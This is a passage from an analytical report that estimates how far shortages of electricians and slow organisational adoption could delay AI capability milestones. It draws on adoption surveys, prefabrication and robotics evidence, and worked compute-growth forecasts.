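Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, just like a programmer who works with it all day.

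Organisations have good reasons to be slow in putting AI to use. MIT Sloan quotes Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, as saying that few people start their week with a blank slate to redesign their work. Employees rely on routines to do most of their jobs without deciding everything afresh, and a company that dropped all its routines at once would struggle to serve its customers, however many AI specialists it had.

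### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, AI can explain how to use it, which reduces the need for specialists. A clerk can describe a task to an AI model in plain language and ask for instructions at each step. About half of McKinsey's respondents who use AI at work said it had helped them develop new skills, and 80% said it had made them more productive.

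Coding agents can also do some of the engineering, such as writing the software that connects a model to a firm's records, which used to need a team of programmers. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. If agents can replace purchased software, they can probably also help organisations deploy AI.

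Bonney and colleagues find that workers sometimes use AI even when their firms have not adopted it. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI on the job, and 5.2% of all working hours involved it, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures reported by TechInformed. That share of hours is above the range Narayanan and Kapoor cited, although the two surveys may measure hours differently. The leading AI companies' revenue has also multiplied within a few years, which is hard to explain unless many customers find their products useful now.

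AI companies can supply engineers to customers that lack them. The data-analysis company Palantir has long placed its own staff, whom it calls forward-deployed engineers, inside customers' organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic now hire people for similar jobs. The consultancy Accenture said in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 employees to work with Anthropic's models. An engineer who has connected a model to five banks' systems will probably connect the sixth much faster, so sharing engineers spreads scarce experience further than if each bank hired its own.

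But the number of engineers limits how many customers can get personal service. If 1,000 engineers work in teams of four and spend six months with each customer, they can serve 500 customers a year. That could cover many of the world's largest companies within a few years, but not millions of small ones. Small firms will have to rely on products they can set up without an engineer.

### What the adoption figures suggest

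The breadth of adoption supports those who expect AI to spread quickly. To compare the speed of two technologies at different stages, it helps to use the odds of adoption:

odds = share that has adopted ÷ share that has not

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, so the odds that a firm uses AI tripled in four years. Part of the rise is due to Eurostat adding one more technology to its definition in 2025. Electric motors went from about 5% of factory power to 50% in roughly 20 years, so the odds grew about 1.8-fold every four years. On this measure, AI is spreading nearly twice as fast. If the odds keep tripling every four years, half of EU firms will use AI by about 2030.

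The depth of AI use looks much more like David's history of electric motors. Eurostat counts any firm that uses AI for at least one purpose, while the figures for electric motors measure how much of the work the motors did. A closer comparison is the share of American working hours that involve AI, which is about 5%, near the share for electric motors in 1899.

The use of agents grew at large organisations and stalled at small ones, which is also some evidence against the optimists' view that AI removes the need for specialists. If it did, small firms should have gained the most, because they employ the fewest specialists. Small firms may have less need for agents, and one year's change in one survey is weak evidence. Still, the difference is what one would expect if agents need engineers to connect them and people to check their work.

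In the ECB survey, firms founded around or after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 were more likely than older firms to use AI intensively, while the share of intensive users was about 7–8% in every size class. A young firm probably has no more specialists than a large old one, but it has fewer old systems and habits to change. This suggests that reorganisation limits intensive use more than hiring does.

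The insurer shows why AI that writes software may not shorten adoption much. Suppose it needs 1 month to choose tasks, 4 to connect its systems, 3 to test the model, 6 to redesign the work and 2 to train staff, each step following the last. Adoption takes 16 months. If coding agents cut the connection work to 1 month, it still takes 13. To go much faster, the insurer would have to test and redesign faster, and both depend on its own experienced people. (The durations are illustrative.)

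Forecasters should therefore expect AI use to become common quickly, but deep use to take much longer. Hiring more AI specialists would help some firms, but probably wouldn't remove most of the delay.

### Could slow adoption also slow capability?

Slow adoption could delay new capabilities by leaving AI companies with less revenue to spend on compute. Suppose it reduces the growth of a developer's spending on compute from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year. If computation per dollar keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, its compute grows about 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.1-fold:

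ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.1 ≈ 0.8

The exponential growth rate falls by nearly a fifth. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, METR's time horizon would then also grow about a fifth more slowly, so a capability four years away would arrive about ten months late.

Staff shortages would have to slow revenue growth a great deal to cause a delay that long. Large organisations, which can pay for the most AI, are adopting it fastest. Small firms that lack expertise probably account for much less of the market. Only 20% of McKinsey's respondents said the running costs of AI had limited its use, and most expected their organisations to invest more.

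Any effect would also arrive late. Developers have already committed money to many of the sites due in 2027 and 2028, and investors fund data centres years before customers pay to use them. A developer with fewer customers than expected would have spare computers, which it could use to train new models. Weak adoption could therefore speed up research for a year or two before lower revenue slowed it down.

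## Can AI guidance, robots and prefabrication replace scarce workers in time?

Builders can need fewer skilled workers on site if they assemble electrical and cooling systems in factories, have AI guide less experienced workers, or use robots for some of the work. Factory assembly already saves a lot of work on site and is spreading quickly. AI guidance and robots might eventually save more, but so far they do little of what electricians and pipefitters do. Much of the improvement they need would have to come from the advanced AI whose arrival forecasters are trying to predict.

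### Moving the wiring into factories

In a conventional project, crews install switchgear, batteries, pumps and pipes piece by piece in a half-finished building. With prefabrication, factory workers mount the same equipment on a steel frame, wire it, test it and send it by truck to the site, where a crew lifts it into place and connects it. The factory workers can do their work while other crews are still pouring the foundations.

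*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that the electrical and cooling work in an AI data centre takes about 12,000 hours on site per megawatt. Moving that work into factories would cut this to 4,500 hours and reduce the hours of licensed electricians by about 85%. A 50 MW building would take 12–18 months instead of 18–24. These figures are not measurements but come from a model that the authors' company, SemiAnalysis, sells to investors. Some suppliers of prefabricated equipment contributed to the research.

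The model also implies that data centres need more electricians than CSIS thinks. Bontigui and colleagues put electricians' share of all construction hours at 30–40%, which is at least 3,600–4,800 hours per megawatt, compared with 1,800 in CSIS's estimate. Without prefabrication, they expect a shortage of electricians to emerge in 2027, with Texas and Ohio among the worst affected. Applied to the 30 GW a year that Rystad Energy forecasts, their figures give:

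| Share of new capacity that is fully prefabricated | Electricians needed on site at a time | Share of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54,000–72,000 | 7–9% |
| Half | 31,000–41,000 | 4–5% |
| All | 8,000–11,000 | About 1% |

The middle row is optimistic for the next two years. SemiAnalysis expects modular construction to reach just over 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028, and many of those sites will use it for only part of the building. Most developers also already install some factory-wired equipment, so they have achieved part of the saving.

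Results from actual projects are narrower. In Mission Critical's *Getting Tangible Benefits From Prefab*, a data-centre builder reports installing prefabricated exterior panels in 5 weeks instead of the usual 16, but these panels don't replace the work of electricians. Amazon's Project Houdini comes closer to replacing their work, because its factories deliver sections of a server hall with power and cabling already installed. Amazon expects this to cut fitting-out from about 15 weeks to 2 or 3.

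It is less clear how much labour Houdini saves. SemiAnalysis estimates more than 50,000 electrician-hours per module, while Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives up to 50,000 per data centre. The second figure is more plausible, because by SemiAnalysis's own figures 50,000 hours would cover all the electrical work for 10–14 MW, which is a lot for one 45-foot module.

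### Do the factories have enough workers?

Prefabrication moves some of the hours worked on the building site to the factory. Skilled union workers assemble all the modules made by Cupertino Electric, Amazon's main partner on Houdini, according to the company's *Edgerton Wisconsin Modular Warehouse*. If a factory employs electricians who would otherwise have worked on site, the country gains only to the extent that they work faster indoors, with the same tools and the same task every day.

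However, the factory can be somewhere with more electricians. EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution* cites a Pew Research Center analysis that found 67% of data centres planned or under construction are in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas. Contractors on rural sites are considering worker camps to house their electricians. Houdini's factories are in Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka, where employees can go home at night. Prefabrication therefore eases a shortage in a town like Abilene more than a national one.

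Factories could struggle to keep their electricians because data-centre sites pay more. Basic wages are almost equal, at about $33 an hour in the factory and $34 on site, but overtime and bonuses bring a data-centre electrician's pay to roughly $63. Factory space is scarce too. Vertiv, a large equipment maker, needs over 12 months to deliver its modular systems, and manufacturers favour customers with big orders. A developer that orders from Vertiv at the end of 2026 will probably wait until 2028, although it can prepare the site in the meantime.

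Prefabrication also leaves some of the most demanding work on site. A factory can test each module alone, but engineers have to test the whole building with its real grid connection, generators and batteries, and rehearse failures such as a sudden loss of power. This testing takes 3–8 months. Some operators and contractors complain that modules have been unreliable. If a module arrives with faults, the developer needs a crew on site at short notice.

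### Can AI turn beginners into skilled workers?

An apprentice could point a phone or headset camera at an electrical panel, and an AI model would identify the parts and give the next step. The model would compare the finished connection with the drawing before anyone switched on the power. A journeyman would then need to handle only the difficult cases.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to become important before robots do. They argue that once AI can do most cognitive work, expertise will be plentiful but robots scarce, while billions of people already have capable hands. Companies would therefore use AI to direct human workers first and build robot factories later. Davidson and Hadshar think AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

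That gain depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones, since good guidance might bring everyone closer to the best. A reader of the essay, quoting David Manheim, objects that Davidson and Hadshar assume worker quality follows a normal distribution. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI direction could achieve more than they estimate. But this is true only if the best workers owe their advantage to knowledge that a model can pass on, and a master electrician's speed also comes from years of manual practice.

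The most encouraging evidence for AI guidance comes from office work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little. These gains may not carry over to apprentices, who have to turn an instruction into a sound connection inside a crowded cabinet, while an agent can paste a suggested reply into a chat.

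*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI guidance helps novices with physical work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use leading AI models. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

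Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The AI group did better on many intermediate steps. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often recommended the wrong materials for a DNA-copying task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

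The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones would probably help more. Guidance should also be more useful on a building site than it was in the laboratory, because an apprentice works beside a journeyman who can correct the model's mistakes. But the participants could try each task as often as they liked, whereas a wiring mistake on a building site can kill someone or destroy a transformer that takes years to replace.

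A trial of AI guidance in the trades would have to compare it with good written instructions, because a clear manual may already provide much of the benefit. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people did physical tasks, including applying a tourniquet, with AI guidance, with paper instructions and with no help. The experiment had only 12 participants, far too few to predict how much AI would help a construction crew.

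Guidance might also be most useful to beginners, even where the shortage is of experienced workers. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* reports that companies running finished data centres are increasingly confident they can train junior staff. They lack senior people who know, for example, where to find a spare transformer and how to install it without interrupting service. A model that helps a beginner follow a procedure doesn't supply that judgement.

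AI guidance could still save senior workers' time. In the earlier example of a country that doubles its apprentice intake, 224,000 apprentices each take up a tenth of a journeyman's time, the equivalent of 22,400 full-time journeymen. If AI answered enough questions to halve this, the equivalent of 11,200 journeymen could return to other work. That is more than the trade grows in a year at the old intake, and it requires much less of AI than replacing an apprenticeship.

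### What robots do on building sites

*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that the most successful construction robots so far have been small machines that repeat one task. The tool company DeWalt and its partner August Robotics have built one for data centres. It drives across a concrete floor and drills holes for server racks and the supports for overhead equipment. In a press release, DEWALT (2026) claims that the robots drilled over 90,000 holes and saved 80 weeks across ten data-centre projects.

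That is eight weeks per project. Fast Company's *This simple robot could drastically speed up data center construction* reports that the drilling takes workers up to two months in a large data centre, but takes three or four robots only days. DeWalt's claim therefore seems to assume that each week saved on drilling brings completion a week closer. An executive at its parent company says the next stage of construction can't start until the holes are drilled, but a builder who could work elsewhere in the building in the meantime would save less time.

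The robots make drilling much faster but save little of the labour needed to build a data centre. Each hole takes a robot 80 to 180 seconds, and a data centre needs more than 10,000 holes. If people take ten times as long, 10,000 holes would take them roughly 2,200 to 5,000 hours. A 50 MW building needs 600,000 hours of work for its electrical and cooling systems alone, so the robot replaces the equivalent of less than 1% of that. The robot also needs a digital plan of the holes, a guiding station and a trained operator, according to *DeWalt Debuts Hole-Drilling Autonomous Robot “Boris” for Data Center Construction* (Thorpe, 2026).

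Larger machines have begun to work without an operator. Bedrock Robotics fits existing excavators with equipment that lets them dig by themselves, and says these excavators are now in use on projects for two large American contractors (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). In October the company raised another $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion (Thibault, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding*). Autonomous excavators could relieve a shortage of equipment operators, but digging is only part of the groundwork, which takes about 5 of the 18–24 months of a conventional build.

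Surveys make robots look more common than they are. The trade magazine Contractor reports that 79% of contractors in a BuiltWorlds survey used robots on their sites in 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. For 32% of contractors, that use was a test on at least one project. Most respondents valued robots for accuracy, and fewer valued them for reducing manual effort. The survey doesn't show what share of the work robots did.

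Limited ability, rather than price, probably keeps general-purpose robots off building sites. Nobody yet sells a robot that can pull cable through a crowded ceiling and connect it as reliably as an electrician. But Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced one worker who costs $30 an hour. Even on a 40-hour week, it would take only 25 weeks.

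Reliability matters more for wiring than for drilling. At DeWalt's claimed accuracy of 99.97%, about 27 of the 90,000 holes were wrong, and a crew can drill those again, but a single bad connection in high-voltage equipment can cause a fire. Even a robot reliable enough for wiring would be scarce at first, since manufacturers would have to build factories and secure motors, sensors and other parts before they could supply thousands of sites.

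### Licences, safety and liability

Rules can limit how much skilled labor the technology saves, even when it works. In many American states a licensed electrician has to do or supervise electrical work, and federal safety rules let only qualified people work on live equipment. Using an AI model doesn't change an apprentice's status under these rules.

The saving then depends on how long checking the work takes. A journeyman who can check a guided trainee's job in a quarter of the time she would need to do it herself can cover four times as much work, but only a third more if checking takes three-quarters of the time. A contractor that could be sued for a fire has good reason to prefer the slower check until insurers have seen years of results. It may also be unclear whether the contractor or the AI company should pay for a mistake in the model's instructions.

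Factories have an advantage here because they can repeat an approved design many times. For Houdini, Amazon has one party validate the design and another validate the physical build, instead of relying only on engineers' approval at each site. Trucks carrying modules wider than roughly 16 feet, however, need a bridge review that takes 7–21 days in each state, and the limits differ between states. Insurers may also refuse to cover more than one or two racks of expensive AI chips per truck.

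### Help that arrives after the forecast date

Forecasters can't count on an AI system to prevent delays that occur before it exists. Suppose a forecaster expects AI that can direct inexperienced electricians to arrive in 2029, and the developer needs a new data centre to train it. People will have to wire that data centre without the AI's help. If a shortage of electricians delays the building by six months, the AI will also arrive six months late.

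It can still shorten later delays. Suppose a second, more advanced milestone would follow four years after the first, and a worsening shortage would add another six months in between. If AI guidance takes two years to reach most sites and then ends the shortage, it prevents about half of the second delay. The later milestone arrives nine months late instead of twelve, while the first is still six months late. (The figures are illustrative.)

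AI can speed up its own research sooner than construction, because a laboratory can run AI on computers it already has, while physical work has to wait for equipment. Binder uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast production could expand after the arrival of AGI. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. But it would start with very few robots, so total production would at first take several years to double, and electricity generation about four.

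Binder also expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early years. AGI's arrival could therefore worsen the shortage of electricians before robots relieve it. The AI-directed workers Davidson and Hadshar describe might fill part of that gap, but contractors would be hiring and training them during the same rush. Binder's estimate assumes that AGI can operate robots well from the start, so relief could take longer than he thinks.

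Weaker AI can help before then. Bontigui and colleagues describe software that cuts the electrical design of a data centre from more than two months of work by several engineers to a few hours of computing and a review by one engineer. The software could spread quickly because it needs no new machines, but it saves time for design engineers rather than for the workers who do the wiring.

Before a laboratory can train a model in 2028, crews have to wire much of the new capacity during 2027. Developers can still install modules they have already ordered and use drilling robots and AI systems that are on sale now. Technology that first works well in 2028 will mostly affect the compute available from 2029 or 2030.

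## How much delay should a forecaster add?

A labour shortage delays an AI milestone by taking away compute or research that developers would otherwise have had. A forecaster has to estimate that loss, then how much longer developers will take to reach the milestone because of it. The loss is harder to estimate than the delay, because a lack of power, equipment or permits might have caused the same loss even without the labour shortage.

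The estimate takes six steps:

1. Name the forecast. The date when an AI system can first do some task depends mainly on the leading developers' compute and research. The share of firms using AI depends more on the compute available to serve customers and on the firms' own staff.
2. Find the workforce on the critical path. For a model that a laboratory will train in 2028, that includes the people who wire data centres in 2027.
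3. Check whether a lack of workers would still cause a delay after allowing for power, equipment and permits.
4. Subtract any scarcity that the trend behind the forecast already reflects.
5. Convert the remaining loss into time.
6. Weight the result by the probability of the shortage.

### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster expects some capability to arrive once effective compute is 10,000 times what it is today. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. For algorithmic efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth a year. The time to the target is:

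years = ln(target) ÷ (ln(compute growth) + ln(algorithmic growth))

Without a shortage, this gives:

ln 10,000 ÷ (ln 3.3 + ln 3) ≈ 4.0 years

Now suppose a lack of electricians cuts the growth of compute to 2.5-fold a year:

ln 10,000 ÷ (ln 2.5 + ln 3) ≈ 4.6 years

The capability arrives about seven months later than it would without the shortage if researchers keep improving algorithms as fast as before, despite having fewer computers for experiments. The exponential growth rate of compute has fallen by 23% (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3 is about 0.77). If algorithmic progress slows by the same percentage, the capability takes 5.2 years to arrive, about 15 months longer than without the shortage.

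Some evidence supports the longer delay. By one estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years and surveyed others, but at small scale they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from methods that save more as developers use more compute. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also reduce what developers gain from methods they already know. But METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expects developers to respond to limits on compute by investing more in algorithms, which would partly offset the loss.

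All these inputs are assumptions, and the fall to 2.5-fold implies a severe shortage. By the earlier formula for lengthening waits, it would require data centres to take nearly three months longer to build each year. After four and a half years, compute would arrive more than a year late. Evidence from American sites suggests delays of a few months at some of them, but there is no sign yet that labour is adding another three months every year.

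### One late delivery or slower growth?

A single delay costs much less than a lasting slowdown. Suppose all new compute arrives six months late and the wait then gets no longer. In the worked case, compute provides 52% of the growth in effective compute, so if algorithms stay on schedule the target moves by:

6 months × 0.52 ≈ 3 months

If algorithms also fall six months behind, developers reach the target a full six months later. Neither delay depends on how far away the target is. If growth slows instead, developers fall further behind every year.

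| Rise in effective compute | Time without a shortage | Compute six months late once | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute and algorithms both slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.0 years | +3 months | +3 months | +7 months |
| 10,000-fold | 4.0 years | +3 months | +7 months | +15 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6.0 years | +3 months | +10 months | +22 months |

METR's paper makes a similar point about its time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. The horizon of OpenAI's o1 was 39 minutes. If it doubled every 218 days, it would reach one month after roughly eight doublings, about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take one more doubling, or seven months longer. If growth were 23% slower, it would take about 17 months longer.

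A forecaster should find out whether waits are long but steady, or getting longer. If half of builders report a two-month delay in one survey and again a year later, that suggests a one-time delay to schedules, not a growing one.

The delay also depends on when the slowdown begins. Buildings that are nearly finished will open soon, whatever happens to the supply of apprentices. If growth slows only after another year at the old rate, the seven-month delay in the worked case shrinks to five months, and the 15-month delay to 11.

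### How fast do algorithms improve?

The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year for training large models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of developing a model. The higher estimates partly reflect a wider definition, which includes improvements made after the main training run.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time to a 10,000-fold rise without a shortage | Delay if only compute slows | Delay if both slow |
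|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.4 years | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 4.0 years | 7 months | 15 months |
| 3.5-fold | 3.8 years | 6 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 2.6 years | 3 months | 10 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because developers depend less on new data centres. But if algorithms slow along with compute, the delay is ten months even at the fastest rate in the table. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute affects the delay more than whether efficiency triples or grows 3.5-fold.

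MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.) Its figures describe how quickly developers find ways to use less compute to reach a capability level that AI has already reached. They help predict when followers will catch up, but are a poor guide to how soon the leaders will develop new capabilities.

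### Labour's share of the delay

In the worked case, a lack of electricians causes the whole fall in compute growth from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year. But limited power supply might slow the build-out even if electricians were plentiful. Suppose power alone would hold growth to 2.8-fold, and the lack of electricians lowers it to 2.5-fold. The electrician shortage then accounts for about three of the seven months of delay, or seven of the 15 if algorithms slow too. If power alone would hold growth to 2.5-fold, training more electricians would not speed it up, and the forecaster should add no delay for labour.

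The choice of trend can affect the forecast as much as the shortage does. Growth of 3.3-fold a year is an average since 2022 that includes the surge of 2023. Growth over the latest year was 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, reaching the target takes 4.5 years, nearly six months longer than at 3.3-fold, before any adjustment for labour.

A forecaster who starts from 2.6-fold has already counted any labour shortage that helped to slow growth, and should add a delay only if they expect the shortage to get worse. A forecaster who starts from 3.3-fold has more room to add a delay, but first needs a reason to think that labour caused the slowdown. Epoch AI finds signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but says the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia, for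 example, had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

The last step is to allow for the chance that no serious shortage happens. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the slowdown that costs 15 months, a 30% chance to a single late delivery that costs three, and a 50% chance to no delay from labour:

0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 4 months

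The average delay is four months, but half the probability is on no delay and a fifth is on more than a year. A forecaster who gives a range of dates should therefore barely change the early end and add much more than four months to the late end.

### A published estimate of slower compute

The longest delays in published work come from forecasts in which compute growth slows for reasons other than worker shortages. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) predict when AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate. They predict 2029 if past trends continue and 2033 under OpenAI's projections of its spending. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

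In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers use more compute for experiments. The main version doesn't include researchers. Whitfill and colleagues derive the rule mentioned earlier, that growth in time horizons slows by the same percentage as growth in compute, from the steady growth of both between 2019 and 2025. The 15-month version of the worked case also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth.

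Their delay is longer because they project a much deeper slowdown. They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then extended the series to 2030 using the company's spending forecasts, as reported by The Information. In their projection, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028, then slows sharply. Progress that would have taken the last year or two on the old trend takes five years or more, so growth falls to perhaps a quarter of its former rate, compared with about three-quarters in the worked case. Milestones that require longer tasks or higher reliability are delayed more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028.

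To test the rule, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in compute. As the rule predicts, time horizons rose with compute in almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, each further gain needs more compute than the last, so slower compute growth causes a longer delay. When the forecasting model includes the flattening, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

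Leaving researchers out of the model makes little difference. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give human labour a weight of about two-thirds in algorithmic research and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. They add that hiring may slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both, in which case the reduction would return to 50%.

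The model's more doubtful assumption is that AI never improves its own software fast enough for progress to accelerate without more compute. If it does, the model's estimated delays are too long. Its dates are also outdated, because it assumes that time horizons double every seven months, and recently they have doubled about every four. On the faster trend, AI might complete month-long tasks before OpenAI's spending slows, in which case the slowdown would hardly delay that milestone.

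For a forecaster interested in labour, the rule is more useful than the dates because it converts any slowdown in compute into a delay. But it doesn't show that a shortage of workers caused the whole slowdown. OpenAI's spending projections reflect what the company expects to need and afford, as well as what builders can deliver.

### Errors that make the delay too long

Adding together delays that happen at the same time is an easy mistake. Suppose a site has a 50% chance of waiting six extra months for electricians and, separately, a 50% chance of waiting six extra months for a transformer. Each risk costs three months on average, so adding them gives six. But there is a 25% chance that both happen, and the site is then six months late, not twelve. The correct average is:

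0.75 × 6 = 4.5 months

The same applies to large campuses. If crews work on ten buildings side by side and each is two months late, the campus is two months late. Epoch AI expects developers to build very large data centres in phases that partly overlap. It also notes that a developer may use the early buildings to reduce the risks in later ones. In that case the later buildings wait for the early ones, and some of the delays add up.

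Forecasters can also go wrong by treating every announced project as planned capacity. Rystad Energy expects American developers to build well under half of what they have announced for 2027–2030, so counting it all would overstate the need for electricians about two and a half times. When most of the extra projects fail to appear, it will look as if a labour shortage had delayed them, although many never had power, a customer or local approval. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and each cancellation leaves more electricians for other projects.

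Most of the 81,000 annual job openings for American electricians are routine replacements for workers who leave, so an estimate of delay should count only openings that stay unfilled or work that crews finish late.

Forecasters can also overstate the delay by applying an American shortage to the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022. Suppose a lack of electricians slows the growth of American capacity to 2.5-fold a year, while capacity elsewhere keeps growing 3.3-fold. If the target depends on world compute, the delay in the worked case is a little under four months instead of seven. It would be shorter still if chip buyers sent the processors they couldn't install in Texas to sites abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that developers can often use a machine remotely, so American laboratories could use those sites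 too.

A forecaster would make the opposite mistake by assuming that foreign sites will cover any American shortfall. Those sites also need power and electricians, and governments may restrict chip exports.

### How laboratories protect frontier training

When compute is scarce, a laboratory can keep training its most advanced models on schedule by giving less compute to everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers. In 2024, only about a tenth of its R&D compute went to final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Epoch AI finds that final runs also use a minority of R&D compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

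If the 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final training used about 5% of OpenAI's compute. For illustration, the company might have 100 units, with 50 serving customers, 45 running experiments and 5 training the final model. If all new deliveries stopped for a year, it could still make the next final run five times as large by taking 20 units from the other 95. It couldn't repeat this the following year, because another fivefold increase would need 125 units. If some new compute arrived each year, it could continue for longer, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of one or two years.

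A laboratory can keep one model on schedule by taking compute from its customers or its experiments, but later progress may still slow. If it takes machines from customers, it loses revenue that could have paid for the next data centre. If it takes them from experiments, its researchers find fewer improvements, which sets back the model after next.

Laboratories can also outbid other companies for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest laboratories probably used less than half. In Epoch AI's example, the top two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. The table starts from a world total of 100 and adds a shortage that cuts yearly world growth to 2.3-fold.

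| After two years | No shortage | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| World compute | 900 | 529 |
| Top two laboratories | 320 | 320 |
| Everyone else | 580 | 209 |

OpenAI and Anthropic lose no compute, while everyone else has 64% less than they would have had. This group would include smaller developers, universities, and companies that use AI for things other than language, such as recommending videos. Ordinary users of the leading chatbots might notice the shortage less, because the two laboratories would use much of their larger share of compute to serve customers.

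But the shortage also means the laboratories would sooner need all the compute in the world. They would reach that limit in just under three years, whereas without the shortage they could keep quadrupling their compute for about five and a half. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's, and a shortage of builders would slow them as much as anyone else.

Signs of this kind of competition for compute appeared in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of using an AI processor rose by about 30%, and that Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 site and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for the text AI models process and produce seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect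 chatbots?*, developers point to usage limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of scarce compute. Demand alone could explain these signs, so they don't show that a shortage of electricians caused them.

A forecaster who expects a moderate shortage of builders in 2027 could therefore leave a capability forecast for 2028 almost unchanged, but expect higher prices and tighter usage limits that year. If the shortage lasted, it would justify a longer delay for capabilities expected in the early 2030s, because by then the leading laboratories may have little compute left to take from others.
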